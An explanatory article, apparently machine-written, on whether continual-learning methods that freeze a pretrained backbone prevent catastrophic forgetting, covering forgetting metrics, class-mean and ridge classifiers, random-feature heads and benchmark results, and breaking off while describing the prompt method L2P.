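# Do Frozen-Backbone Methods Prevent Forgetting in Continual Learning? What Benchmarks Show About Stability and Plasticity

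## Continual learning, frozen backbones and how forgetting is measured

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. Ordinary training mixes all the examples together and passes over them many times, whereas in continual learning they come in blocks. For example, an image classifier might train on ten kinds of animal now and ten kinds of vehicle a month later, and then have to tell all twenty apart. The practical motive is mostly to avoid the cost of retraining. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), firms tend to retrain a whole network from scratch on old and new data together, because training it further on the new data alone ruins what it could do before.

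Since about 2022, many methods have started from a large network already trained on millions of images and kept its weights fixed. This network, the backbone, turns an input into a list of numbers, the features, and a final classifier, the head, turns the features into one score per class. The methods train only small parts added to the backbone, or just compute a list of class averages. Fixing the weights preserves what the backbone has learned, but the whole system (backbone, added parts and head) may still forget, and it may be less able to learn new tasks. The extent of both depends on what exactly stays fixed and on how one measures forgetting.

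### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity dilemma

Training a network on a second task moves its weights towards values that suit that task, and nothing keeps them near the values that suited the first. Researchers expected early on that this would cause some forgetting, and in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

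In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a neural network could lose what it had learned when it was trained on new material. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered all of them, and then the 17 corresponding sums with a two. After a single learning trial on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones properly. It even got worse at 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets. They also used a network to repeat an older memory experiment in which people learned one list of pairs and then a second list with the same cues. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of their answers from the first, while the network remembered almost none. They called the interference "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people. Roger Ratcliff reported the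 same effect in 1990.

The same network learned both lists when the examples were mixed together, so a lack of capacity did not cause the interference. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates and freezing some of the connection weights, but none of these reduced the interference to a satisfactory level. However, their network had no broad pretraining, which today's frozen-backbone methods rely on.

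The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg posed a wider version of the problem before anyone spoke of catastrophic forgetting. His theory of how brains keep their memories stable, adaptive resonance theory, dates from 1976, and van de Ven and colleagues cite a 1982 work of his for the phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma". Grossberg explains in *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* that he prefers this name because a learner has to be able to learn fast (plasticity) without being forced to forget just as fast (a loss of stability). His *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* describes the dilemma as a problem of balance. According to *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013), a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it has encoded, while one with too much stability cannot encode new data efficiently.

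A network that stops training forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing new. A frozen backbone starts close to that extreme, so a low forgetting figure for such a method means little unless we also know how well it learned the new tasks.

### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

How hard a sequence of tasks is depends heavily on what the model has to infer at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorted experiments by whether the model receives the task's identity, and this scheme is still used. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes it in more detail.

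A model can learn to classify the ten handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning, the model knows which pair an image belongs to, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as zero and one. In domain-incremental learning, the inputs change from task to task but the question stays the same. For example, the model decides whether each digit is even or odd without knowing which pair it came from. A more natural example is learning to drive in one kind of weather after another. In class-incremental learning, the model has to choose among all ten digits, although it never trained on digits from different pairs together.

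In task-incremental learning, training a separate network for every task trivially prevents forgetting. Knowing the task can also reveal much about the correct class. Older papers call evaluation "multi-head" when the task is known and "single-head" when it is not. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points out that if each task held a single class, multi-head evaluation would reveal the answer.

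Most frozen-backbone research uses the class-incremental setting, which requires both choosing the right class within a task and inferring which task the input came from. Van de Ven and colleagues report that inferring the task is often especially difficult. The difficulty comes from never training on classes from different tasks together, rather than from weight drift. For example, a model trained to distinguish pianos from guitars, and later saxophones from violins, has never had to learn what separates a guitar from a violin.

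Most experiments also use tasks with sharp boundaries and disjoint sets of classes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) lists several looser settings, including one with blurred task boundaries, where the sets of classes overlap.

### What can still change when the backbone is frozen

These experiments nearly always use the same backbone, a Vision Transformer called ViT-B/16 with about 86 million weights. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of them. The sequence then passes through twelve blocks, each with an attention layer that mixes information between the vectors and a small two-layer network that processes each vector separately. The final class token vector serves as the image's features. The backbone is usually pretrained on ImageNet-21K,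 which contains labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories, and a second version is trained further on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K.

Even with those 86 million weights fixed, much else in a system can still change, and authors use "frozen" for systems that differ a lot in how much can change.

The strictest version trains nothing. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, call it SimpleCIL. For each new class it runs the training images through the fixed network and stores the average of their feature vectors:

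mean of class c = (1/K) × (sum of the features of the K training images of class c)

A test image gets the label of the class whose average feature vector is closest in direction to the image's own, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. This is a nearest-class-mean classifier. Adding a class adds one average vector and leaves the others unchanged.

A model with a frozen backbone can still forget if its classification head is trained. The features stay fixed, but gradient descent sets the weights that turn them into class scores, using only images from the current task. This training pushes up the scores of the new classes and does nothing to protect those of the old ones.

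Prompt methods alter the features by inserting learned vectors, called prompts, into the transformer's sequence, where the attention layers mix them with the patches. In *DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), training on task t updates a general prompt shared by all tasks, an "expert" prompt for task t, a key for task t, and the head. The system isn't told the task at test time, so it computes the image's features without any prompt and inserts the expert prompt whose key is nearest to them. Its predecessor, L2P (Learning to Prompt), draws on one pool of prompts for all tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* that such pools allow forgetting in two ways, since later training can overwrite the prompts and can also shift the keys, so that an old image no longer retrieves the prompts that suited it.

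Adapters and LoRA add trainable weights instead of extra vectors. An adapter sits beside the two-layer network in a block, squeezes the 768 numbers down to a few, and expands them again:

output = MLP(x) + ReLU(x · W_down) · W_up

Here MLP is the frozen two-layer network, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W_down and W_up are the trainable matrices. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, the size that Zhou, Cai and colleagues used, this adds 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 new weights per block. LoRA does something similar by adding a product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix.

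Finally, some methods train some or all of the network's weights, but only during the first task. This is called first-session adaptation. Zhou and colleagues' version, APER, tunes a copy of the backbone on the first task, freezes it, and joins its 768 features to the 768 from the original backbone. It then works like SimpleCIL, with class averages of 1,536 numbers. First-session methods stop training after one task partly because, if the network kept changing, the stored averages for early classes would come from an older version of the features than the images later compared with them.

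That staleness can affect any method whose prompts or adapters keep training, even if the backbone's own weights are frozen, because frozen weights don't guarantee frozen features. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods by whether the computation from input to features changes. L2P's prompts alter the network's internal states, and InfLoRA, a LoRA method, merges its low-rank updates into the backbone, so with both methods the same input can yield different features after a later task. The features stay constant only if the whole computation never changes, as in SimpleCIL, or in APER after the first task. Kim and colleagues add that constant features leave the representation with no plasticity.

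### The accuracy matrix and the measures

All the usual measures come from one table of numbers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task each time it finishes one. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on the test images of task j after training on task k, and T for the number of tasks. For three tasks the table might look like this, in per cent:

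| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| Task 2 | 84 | 88 | | 86 |
| Task 3 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 82.7 |

Final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

final accuracy = (1/T) × (a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)) = (80 + 82 + 86) / 3 = 82.7

Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the right-hand column, which gives the accuracy on everything learned so far after each step. Here it is (90 + 86 + 82.7) / 3 = 86.2. It is usually higher than final accuracy because the early steps offer fewer classes to confuse. For example, on CIFAR-100 in steps of five classes, Zhou and colleagues report an average incremental accuracy of 87.6% and a final accuracy of 81.3% for SimpleCIL, although nothing in the network changed between the first step and the last. The DualPrompt paper uses "average accuracy" for final accuracy as defined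 here, while other papers use it for the average over steps.

Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, the accuracy on each task just after the model has trained on it. In the notation of *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023), put into the letters used here:

learning accuracy = (1/T) × (a(1, 1) + a(2, 2) + … + a(T, T)) = (90 + 88 + 86) / 3 = 88

The usual measure of plasticity is a(k, k), the accuracy on task k right after training on it. This accuracy is hard to interpret without a reference, so Chaudhry and colleagues define "intransigence" for task k as the accuracy on that task of a model trained on the data from all tasks up to and including k, minus a(k, k).

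Forgetting, again in the definition of Chaudhry and colleagues, is the drop from the best accuracy a task ever had before the last step to its accuracy at the end, averaged over all tasks but the last:

forgetting of task j = (highest of a(1, j), …, a(T−1, j)) − a(T, j)

In the example, task 1 fell from 90 to 80 and task 2 from 88 to 82, so forgetting is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points. Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined a year earlier, compares the end with the diagonal and has the opposite sign:

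backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × (sum over j < T of a(T, j) − a(j, j)) = (−10 − 6) / 2 = −8

Forgetting and backward transfer differ in size only when a task's accuracy improves after training on it has ended. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four steps. Its forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, and its backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

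These quantities are not independent. Split the final accuracy of each old task into what it was when the model learned it and what it lost afterwards:

a(T, j) = a(j, j) − (a(j, j) − a(T, j))

Now average over all T tasks. The first terms average to learning accuracy. The losses add up to T−1 times the forgetting, provided each task was at its best when the model had just learned it, and the last task has had no time to lose anything. Dividing by T gives

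final accuracy = learning accuracy − ((T−1)/T) × forgetting

and in the example 88 − (2/3) × 8 = 82.7, as it should be. If some task peaked later, forgetting counts from the higher peak, and the right-hand side comes out somewhat too low. With backward transfer in place of forgetting (and a plus sign) the identity holds in every case. It also assumes that final accuracy is a plain average over tasks. Many papers instead score all the test images together, which gives the same figure only when the tasks have equally many test images.

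The identity explains why final accuracy alone is a poor measure of the stability-plasticity balance. Van de Ven and colleagues imagine two models trained on two tasks. One learns each task perfectly but forgets the first entirely, while the other learns the first perfectly and never learns the second. Both end with an average accuracy of 50%, but the first model has a learning accuracy of 100% and 100 points of forgetting, while the second has a learning accuracy of 50% and no forgetting.

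An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows the same trade-off. They trained an ordinary network on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task, and varied the number of passes over each task's data. With one, two and five passes, final accuracy was 53%, 49% and 43%, and backward transfer was −8, −25 and −40 points. By the identity, learning accuracy was about 61%, 73% and 81%, so longer training improved learning accuracy but lowered final accuracy. Papers on frozen backbones often report final accuracy and forgetting but omit learning accuracy, which can be approximately recovered in the same way.

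In class-incremental learning, a(j, j) is the accuracy on task j when the classifier chooses among the classes seen up to that task, and a(T, j) is the accuracy on the same task when it chooses among all classes. An old class can therefore lose accuracy simply because a similar new class has become a possible answer. The formula counts this loss as forgetting, even if everything the system stored for the old task is unchanged.

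### The split benchmarks

Most evidence on frozen backbones comes from image datasets whose classes researchers have shuffled and split into tasks. A common shorthand for the split is "B-m Inc-n", where the first task has m classes and each later task has n. B-0 means that all tasks are the same size, so "B-0 Inc-10" on a dataset of 200 classes gives 20 tasks of 10 classes.

| Benchmark | What the images are | Classes used | Common splits |
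|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | Small pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects | 100 | 10 tasks of 10; 20 of 5 |
| Split ImageNet-R | ImageNet classes as cartoons, graffiti, origami and so on, with some hard photographs | 200 | 10 tasks of 20; 40 of 5 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ImageNet-trained models tend to get wrong | 200 | 10 tasks of 20; 20 of 10 |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | 20 tasks of 10 |
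| ObjectNet | Objects in images that are hard for ImageNet-trained models | 200, sampled | 20 tasks of 10 |
| OmniBenchmark | Classes from many different realms | 300, sampled | 10 tasks of 30 |
| VTAB | Five separate datasets, ten classes from each | 50 | 5 tasks of 10 |

Split CIFAR-100 is the older standard benchmark, from when continual learning started with random weights. Wang and colleagues introduced Split ImageNet-R, which has 24,000 training and 6,000 test images, together with DualPrompt. They wanted a dataset whose classes were too varied for a small set of saved examples to represent, and that did not simply repeat ImageNet, which is usually part of the backbone's pretraining data. A year later, Zhou and colleagues added ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark and VTAB because they have a larger domain gap, meaning the difference between the pretraining data and the data of the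 new tasks. Researchers disagree about how new any of these images are to the backbone.

Unlike the other benchmarks, VTAB uses a separate dataset for each task. This probably makes it easier to tell an image's task from its appearance than in CIFAR-100, where classes are grouped into tasks at random.

Accuracy depends on how the classes are split into tasks as well as on the dataset. On ImageNet-A, with the same pretrained backbone, L2P reached a final accuracy of 38.5% on 20 tasks of 10 classes in the 2023 comparison by Zhou, Cai and colleagues, and 41.7% on 10 tasks of 20 classes in the 2024 survey by Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

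## Mathematical results: what freezing guarantees and what it does not

### Class means on fixed features

SimpleCIL, which trains nothing, is simple enough that one can prove what it keeps and what it can lose. Write f(x) for the fixed features of an image x and m_c for the stored average of class c:

score of class c on x = cos(f(x), m_c)

Later tasks change neither f nor m_c, so a test image's score for an old class c is exactly the same after the last task as it was when the class first arrived.

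Accuracy on old classes can still fall. An image of class y gets the right label only if y has the highest score among all classes seen so far, and each task makes that set larger. An image that comes out right against the larger set must also have come out right against the smaller one. So an image that was wrong after task k stays wrong after task k + 1, while some that were right may turn wrong:

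a(k + 1, j) ≤ a(k, j) for every old task j

Suppose each image's feature is a single number and the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest in plain distance. Task 1 has two classes with means 0 and 4, and three test images of the first class lie at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. All three are closer to 0 than to 4, so accuracy on that class is 100%. Task 2 adds a class with mean 1. The image at 0.8 is 0.8 from its own mean but 0.2 from the new one, so it gets the new label. Accuracy on the first class drops to 67%, which the usual formula counts as 33 points of forgetting.

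This loss comes from adding classes. A classifier given the images of all three classes from the start would compute the same three means and make the same mistake. For a nearest-class-mean classifier on fixed features, all measured forgetting is of this kind. Accuracy on each task is highest just after the model learns it, so the identity linking final accuracy, learning accuracy and forgetting holds exactly.

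Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt before Continual Learning*, ran SimpleCIL on ImageNet-R with five task orders. Its final accuracy was 61.35% with a spread of 0.00, both for 10 tasks of 20 classes and for 20 tasks of 10. Its average accuracy over the sequence was 66.97% with 10 tasks and 67.58% with 20, about six points above the final accuracy, although no stored number ever changed. On ImageNet-A, the final accuracy was 49.24%, again with zero spread, and the averages were 58.35% and 59.33%. The averages varied a little with the task order because early accuracy depends on which classes come first.

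The size of the loss depends on how close the new classes lie to the old ones. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, plotted accuracy after each task on seven datasets. They saw no clear downward trend on VTAB, which they tentatively attribute to its tasks coming from different domains.

Papers do not always report this loss. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, used a nearest-class-mean classifier on a frozen Vision Transformer and reached a final accuracy of 83.70% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 90.85% for joint training. They give forgetting figures for most of the other methods in their comparison, but a dash for their own. Its forgetting is almost certainly not zero by the usual formula, although the dash could be read that way.

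None of this applies to a system that trains a head or prompts on top of the frozen network. In *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024) tested several text methods built on the language model BART. On a dataset of 150 kinds of request to a dialogue system, class means over BART's fixed features scored 83.60%. The prompt method L2P, which also keeps BART's weights frozen, scored 30.66%.

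### The ridge classifier

Classifying images by class means leaves some of the information in the features unused. McDonnell and colleagues found that the class means of ImageNet-R are highly correlated, so an image tends to resemble many of them at once. Correcting for this raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

Their correction is ridge regression, an old method for fitting a linear model. Let h_i be the features of training image i, and let y_i be its label, written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 for all others. The head is a matrix W with one column of weights per class. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

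sum over all images i of ‖y_i − Wᵀh_i‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the penalty λ, a positive number, keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = (G + λI)⁻¹ C, with G = sum of h_i h_iᵀ and C = sum of h_i y_iᵀ

Each entry of G is the sum, over all images, of the product of two features. Column c of C is the sum of the feature vectors of all images in class c, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is above zero, the inverse always exists and this W is the only minimizer.

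This equals joint training because G and C are sums over images. After each task, the system adds that task's terms and can discard the images. The order and grouping of the terms don't affect a sum, so after every task G and C are exactly what they would be if computed at once from all the images seen so far. W depends only on G and C, so it is the same too.

Here is an example with two features and λ = 1. Task 1 is a single image of class A with features (1, 0). This gives A the weights (0.5, 0), and A's score on its own image is 0.5. Task 2 is a single image of class B with features (1, 1). Now

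G + I has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2)

C has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1)

W has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4)

The first column of W belongs to A and the second to B. W is exactly the joint solution, yet the score of the old class, A, on its own image has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. B scores 0.2 on that image, so the image is still classified correctly. Showing B first and A second gives the same G, C and W.

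Class means therefore keep every old score unchanged, while the ridge classifier still matches joint training but its old scores can change. New images change G, which can change how the old classes rank against each other, so accuracy on an old task can rise or fall. McDonnell and colleagues saw both in domain-incremental tests, with the network frozen after the first task. On DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, accuracy on each style generally rose as training continued on further styles. On CDDB-Hard, a benchmark for detecting fake images, accuracy on one group of images fell after training on later groups.

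The idea is much older than continual learning. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace it to recursive least squares, a signal-processing method that goes back to the work of Gauss. It updates the weights one example at a time instead of solving the whole system again. Writing P for (G + λI)⁻¹, a new example with features h and label y changes P and then W:

P ← P − (P h hᵀ P) / (1 + hᵀ P h)

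W ← W + P h (yᵀ − hᵀW)

When B's image arrives in the example, the old weights predict 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but the correct values are 0 and 1. P h is (0.2, 0.4), so A's weights move by −0.5 times that vector, from (0.5, 0) to (0.4, −0.2), and B's weights become (0.2, 0.4), as before. Signal engineers usually add a "forgetting factor" that shrinks the weight of old examples, but the ridge classifier leaves it out. Peng and Vidal caution that if the best solutions for different tasks lie far apart, least squares may fit every task poorly, so a classifier that matches the joint solution may still perform badly.

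The proof assumes two conditions that practical systems do not always meet. One is a fixed penalty λ. RanPAC (McDonnell et al.) chooses λ again after each task by testing 17 values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸ on a held-out 20% of that task's images. The final W is then the joint solution for the λ chosen after the last task. Changing λ seems to have little effect. Without first-session adaptation, final accuracy was identical across three random task orders when all classes had the same number of images, and nearly identical otherwise.

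The other condition is that the features stay the same from the first task on. First-session adaptation meets it only in part, because the features are fixed after task 1 but depend on which classes were in task 1. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a version of APER that tunes prompts on the first task had a final accuracy of 42.15% on ImageNet-A with 20 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.09 points over five class orders. The standard deviation for SimpleCIL was zero.

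### Raising the ceiling of fixed features

Order invariance means that a frozen system matches joint training of the same head on the same features, but it does not affect how good those features are. The results of McDonnell and colleagues give an idea of the accuracy gap between a frozen system and a jointly trained network. The table gives final accuracies in per cent. The backbone is frozen in the first four rows and trained only in the last.

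| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.4 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 85.1 | 37.7 |
| Ridge classifier | 87.0 | 67.6 | 54.4 | 86.8 | 62.2 |
| Ridge classifier with random projection | 89.0 | 71.8 | 58.2 | 88.7 | 66.0 |
| Linear head trained jointly by gradient descent | 87.9 | 72.0 | 56.6 | 88.7 | 51.7 |
| Whole network trained jointly | 93.8 | 86.6 | 70.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 |

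The choice of head makes a large difference, especially on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. There the ridge classifier scores about 24 points higher than class means. It also beats the jointly trained linear head by more than ten points, so that head, trained for 30 epochs at a fixed learning rate, was clearly not the best possible linear head. On ImageNet-R, the best frozen system still scores nearly 15 points below joint training of the whole network.

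The random projection in the third row is the main idea of RanPAC. It multiplies the 768 features by a matrix of random numbers, drawn once and never trained, to get 10,000 weighted sums. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each sum:

h = φ(fᵀR), where R is the random matrix and φ the nonlinear function

The ridge classifier then takes h as input instead of f. A linear head can only compute a weighted sum of its input features, so it cannot respond to a combination, such as two features being high together. After the nonlinear step, many of the 10,000 new numbers depend on such combinations, which lets a linear head use them. In a test on ImageNet-R, accuracy rose with the number of projections when φ was included. Without φ, even a very large projection did no better than no projection, as expected, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

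McDonnell and colleagues could also have multiplied every pair of features directly, but 768 features have almost 300,000 distinct pairs, and G would need a row and a column for each. When they tried this with only 100 of the features, random projection recovered most of the benefit. Random projection also makes G large. With 10,000 projections, G has 100 million entries, more than the backbone's 86 million weights, and the system needs it for as long as it keeps learning.

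Momeni and colleagues take a similar route with KLDA, short for kernel linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a cloud of points around its own mean and assumes that all clouds have the same shape, which a shared covariance matrix Σ describes. The score of class c is

score of class c on x = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ m_c − ½ m_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ m_c

When a new class arrives, the system calculates its mean and adds the spread of its images around that mean to Σ, weighted by the number of images. This too is a running sum, so the order of the classes doesn't matter. KLDA first turns the features into D = 5,000 new ones:

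z(x) = √(2/D) × [cos(w_1·x + b_1), …, cos(w_D·x + b_D)]

with random vectors w and random offsets b that stay fixed. The product of two such vectors approximates the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. A flat boundary between the new features can therefore be a curved one between the original features.

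On the 150 dialogue requests, class means scored 83.60%, linear discriminant analysis 93.71%, KLDA 95.90%, and joint fine-tuning of all of BART on all classes 95.33%. On a set of 77 kinds of banking request, the scores were 71.10%, 89.09%, 92.23% and 91.36%, in the same order. Class means and linear discriminant analysis did not vary over three runs, which follows from the mathematics. KLDA varied by up to 1.4 points, presumably because of its random vectors. Averaging five copies of KLDA beat joint fine-tuning on three of the four text datasets, so joint fine-tuning is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit.

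Images were a little harder for KLDA. With DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, it matched joint fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars but fell short on CIFAR-100 (88.81% against 90.30%) and Tiny ImageNet (83.18% against 86.43%). Momeni and colleagues take this as a sign that the vision features are still not expressive enough. They also note that KLDA performs worse when the backbone's features don't suit a domain. KLDA and RanPAC compute every new feature from the backbone's features, so no classifier built on top can distinguish two images whose backbone features are identical.

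### Task identification and within-task prediction

Loss from added classes has a natural place in a theory that Gyuhak Kim, Bing Liu and others published in 2022. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, summarise it. Under modest assumptions, the probability that image x belongs to class j of task t splits into two factors:

P(class j of task t | x) = P(class j | x, task t) × P(task t | x)

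The factor P(class j | x, task t) is within-task prediction, which means choosing among the classes of one task when the task is known. P(task t | x) is task identification. Kim and his co-authors proved that a class-incremental system does well if and only if it does well at both. They also connected task identification to out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting that an image belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on. They proved that performance on each bounds performance on the other, so a system good at one is good at the other.

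For class means on fixed features one can see exactly which factor freezing protects. Turn the scores s_c(x) into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Let E_t be the sum of exp(s_c(x)) over the classes of task t. Then

P(class j | x, task t) = exp(s_j(x)) / E_t

P(task t | x) = E_t / (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_T)

Within-task prediction depends only on scores from task t, which never change, so it stays the same. The denominator in task identification grows with every new task, so the probability of the right task can only shrink. In the example on the line, the image at 0.8 would still get the right label if the classifier were restricted to task 1's classes, because 0.8 is closer to 0 than to 4. SimpleCIL therefore forgets nothing in task-incremental learning, where the task is given.

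The ridge classifier has no such clean split, since new images can change how it compares two old classes. It does guarantee that both factors are the same as under joint training of the head. If prompts, adapters or a head are still being trained, a frozen backbone guarantees neither factor. Momeni and Liu add that trained prompts do little to separate the classes of different tasks.

Momeni and colleagues use the factorisation to justify KLDA. Each class gets its own cloud, so every class can be treated as a separate task. Within-task prediction is then always right, because there is only one class to choose, and the cloud acts as the out-of-distribution detector. This is correct, but it only moves the difficulty into task identification. They also write that the problem of separating classes from different tasks disappears, which is true in the sense that KLDA compares all classes on equal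 terms, as if it had seen them together. Classes whose clouds overlap still get mixed up, which is why classifying by class means, which the same argument would justify, gets only 83.60% where KLDA gets 95.90%.

A later version of the theory, the basis of the prompt method HiDe-Prompt, covers pretrained models and adds a third part called task-adaptive prediction, which is the direct choice among all the classes seen so far. This doesn't change the answer for fixed features, because the added classes enter that choice in the same way.

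### When frozen training forgets less: a linear model

The results so far concern a backbone that never trains. A different question is whether a model that does train on each task would forget less if most of its weights stayed fixed after the first. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, answer it for a linear model with two kinds of weight:

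y = Xᵀu + Zᵀq + noise

Here u holds p shared weights, q holds the task-specific weights, and X and Z are the corresponding inputs. The model learns two tasks in turn. "Frozen training" keeps the value of u learned on task 1 and changes only q. "Initialized training" starts from the same weights and changes both u and q. Both make the smallest weight change that fits the new data exactly. The main results assume random Gaussian inputs and noise, and more task-specific weights than examples in the second task.

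He and colleagues derive the expected forgetting in both cases. With frozen training it is lower when

(positive multiples of ‖u_1‖², ‖u_2‖² and ‖q_2 − q_1‖²) + (a term for the gap between u_1 and u_2) + (noise terms) < ‖q_1‖²

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the true weights of the two tasks. They conclude that freezing wins when the tasks are close together in weight space. The formula supports this only in part. The term in ‖q_2 − q_1‖² does shrink as the tasks approach each other, but the terms in ‖u_1‖² and ‖u_2‖² do not go away. Take two identical tasks without noise, with 100 shared weights, 50 task-specific ones and 20 examples in the second task. Putting these numbers into their coefficients, frozen training forgets less only if ‖q_1‖² is more than about three times ‖u_1‖². That is an odd requirement for a model whose motivation is that most of the knowledge is shared. There is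 a plain reason for it: when the second task repeats the first, updating all the weights is simply more practice.

They tested the idea on small convolutional networks. On Split CIFAR-100, frozen training forgot 23.96 points and initialized training forgot 24.84, with final accuracies of 43.38% and 42.27%. Learning accuracy was lower with frozen training, at 57.37% against 60.72%. When they corrupted images in Split CUB-200 to make the tasks less alike, frozen training forgot slightly more, 23.96 points against 23.21. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are small and the published figures are not fully consistent. By the paper's definitions, learning accuracy minus final accuracy should equal (T − 1)/T times forgetting for both methods. On Split CIFAR-100, that fraction is 0.74 for initialized training and 0.58 for frozen training.

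It is unclear how far this theory applies to frozen pretrained backbones. The frozen weights come from a first task of ordinary size, whereas a pretrained Vision Transformer has learned from millions of images. The networks still lose more than 20 points when most of their weights are fixed, so the remaining trained weights and the growing number of classes are enough to cause large measured forgetting.

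### Data that the model never sees together

Hess, Jha and colleagues argued in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (August 2026) that a model could have perfect stability and perfect plasticity and still do worse than joint training. Suppose that some features would help on both of two datasets, but that simpler shortcuts are enough for each one alone. Networks tend to learn the simpler solution, so training on each dataset in turn produces different shortcuts. Preserving the first model perfectly does not help, because it never learned the shared features.

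Their demonstration uses handwritten digits. In task 1 a small network learns to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, and in task 2 it learns to tell small digits from large ones on noisy images. It is then tested on telling odd from even on noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they keep a copy of the network after each task, join the features of all copies, and train a linear classifier on them with all the data. This ensemble did better than plain sequential training but worse than a network trained on both tasks together, so forgetting explains part of the gap between sequential and joint training.

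The same gap appeared when Hess and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet into four random portions, so the portions did not differ in classes or style. It held for supervised training and for two kinds of training without labels. When the network also trained on stored examples from earlier portions, storing about 15% of the data brought it level with the ensemble, and storing 30% closed about half of the remaining distance to joint training. The ensemble is only a stand-in for a single network that forgets nothing, which might combine old and new features better, but they tested for this and found the effect minor. All their networks started from random weights, so the size of the gap for a large pretrained model is still unknown.

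They note that a frozen backbone bypasses the problem because it learns no features from the new tasks. A ridge classifier can place the boundary between old and new classes without having their images side by side, since G and C already contain everything that joint training of that head would use. But a frozen backbone never acquires the features that emerge only from training on all the classes together, and no sum stored over its existing features can supply them. These missing features may account for some of the 15-point gap on ImageNet-R between the best head on fixed features and the jointly trained network, although McDonnell and colleagues' figures cannot separate this effect from the benefit of adapting the backbone to new images.

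## Published results on split image benchmarks

The proofs cover class means and ridge classifiers but not trained prompts, adapters or heads, so for those the evidence comes from benchmarks.

### Prompt methods: L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, introduced L2P, the first of the prompt methods. It keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key, which is a vector of 768 trainable numbers. For Split CIFAR-100 the pool holds ten prompts of five vectors each. L2P handles a training image in five steps:

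1. The frozen backbone processes the image without any prompt. The resulting 768 features are the query.
2. L2P measures the cosine distance from the query to all ten keys and picks the five prompts with the nearest keys.
3. It puts their 25 vectors in front of the image's own sequence and runs the backbone a second time.
4. It averages the outputs at the 25 prompt positions, and the head turns this average into class scores.
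5. Gradient descent updates the head, the five chosen prompts and their keys.

The training loss has two terms:

loss = classification error + 0.5 × (sum of the distances between the query and the chosen keys)

The second term pulls the chosen keys towards the query, so each key moves towards the kind of image that uses its prompt. The first four steps run the same way at test time, without the task's identity. The pool adds 10 × 5 × 768 parameters for the prompts and 10 × 768 for the keys, a total of 46,080, or about 0.05% of the backbone's parameters.

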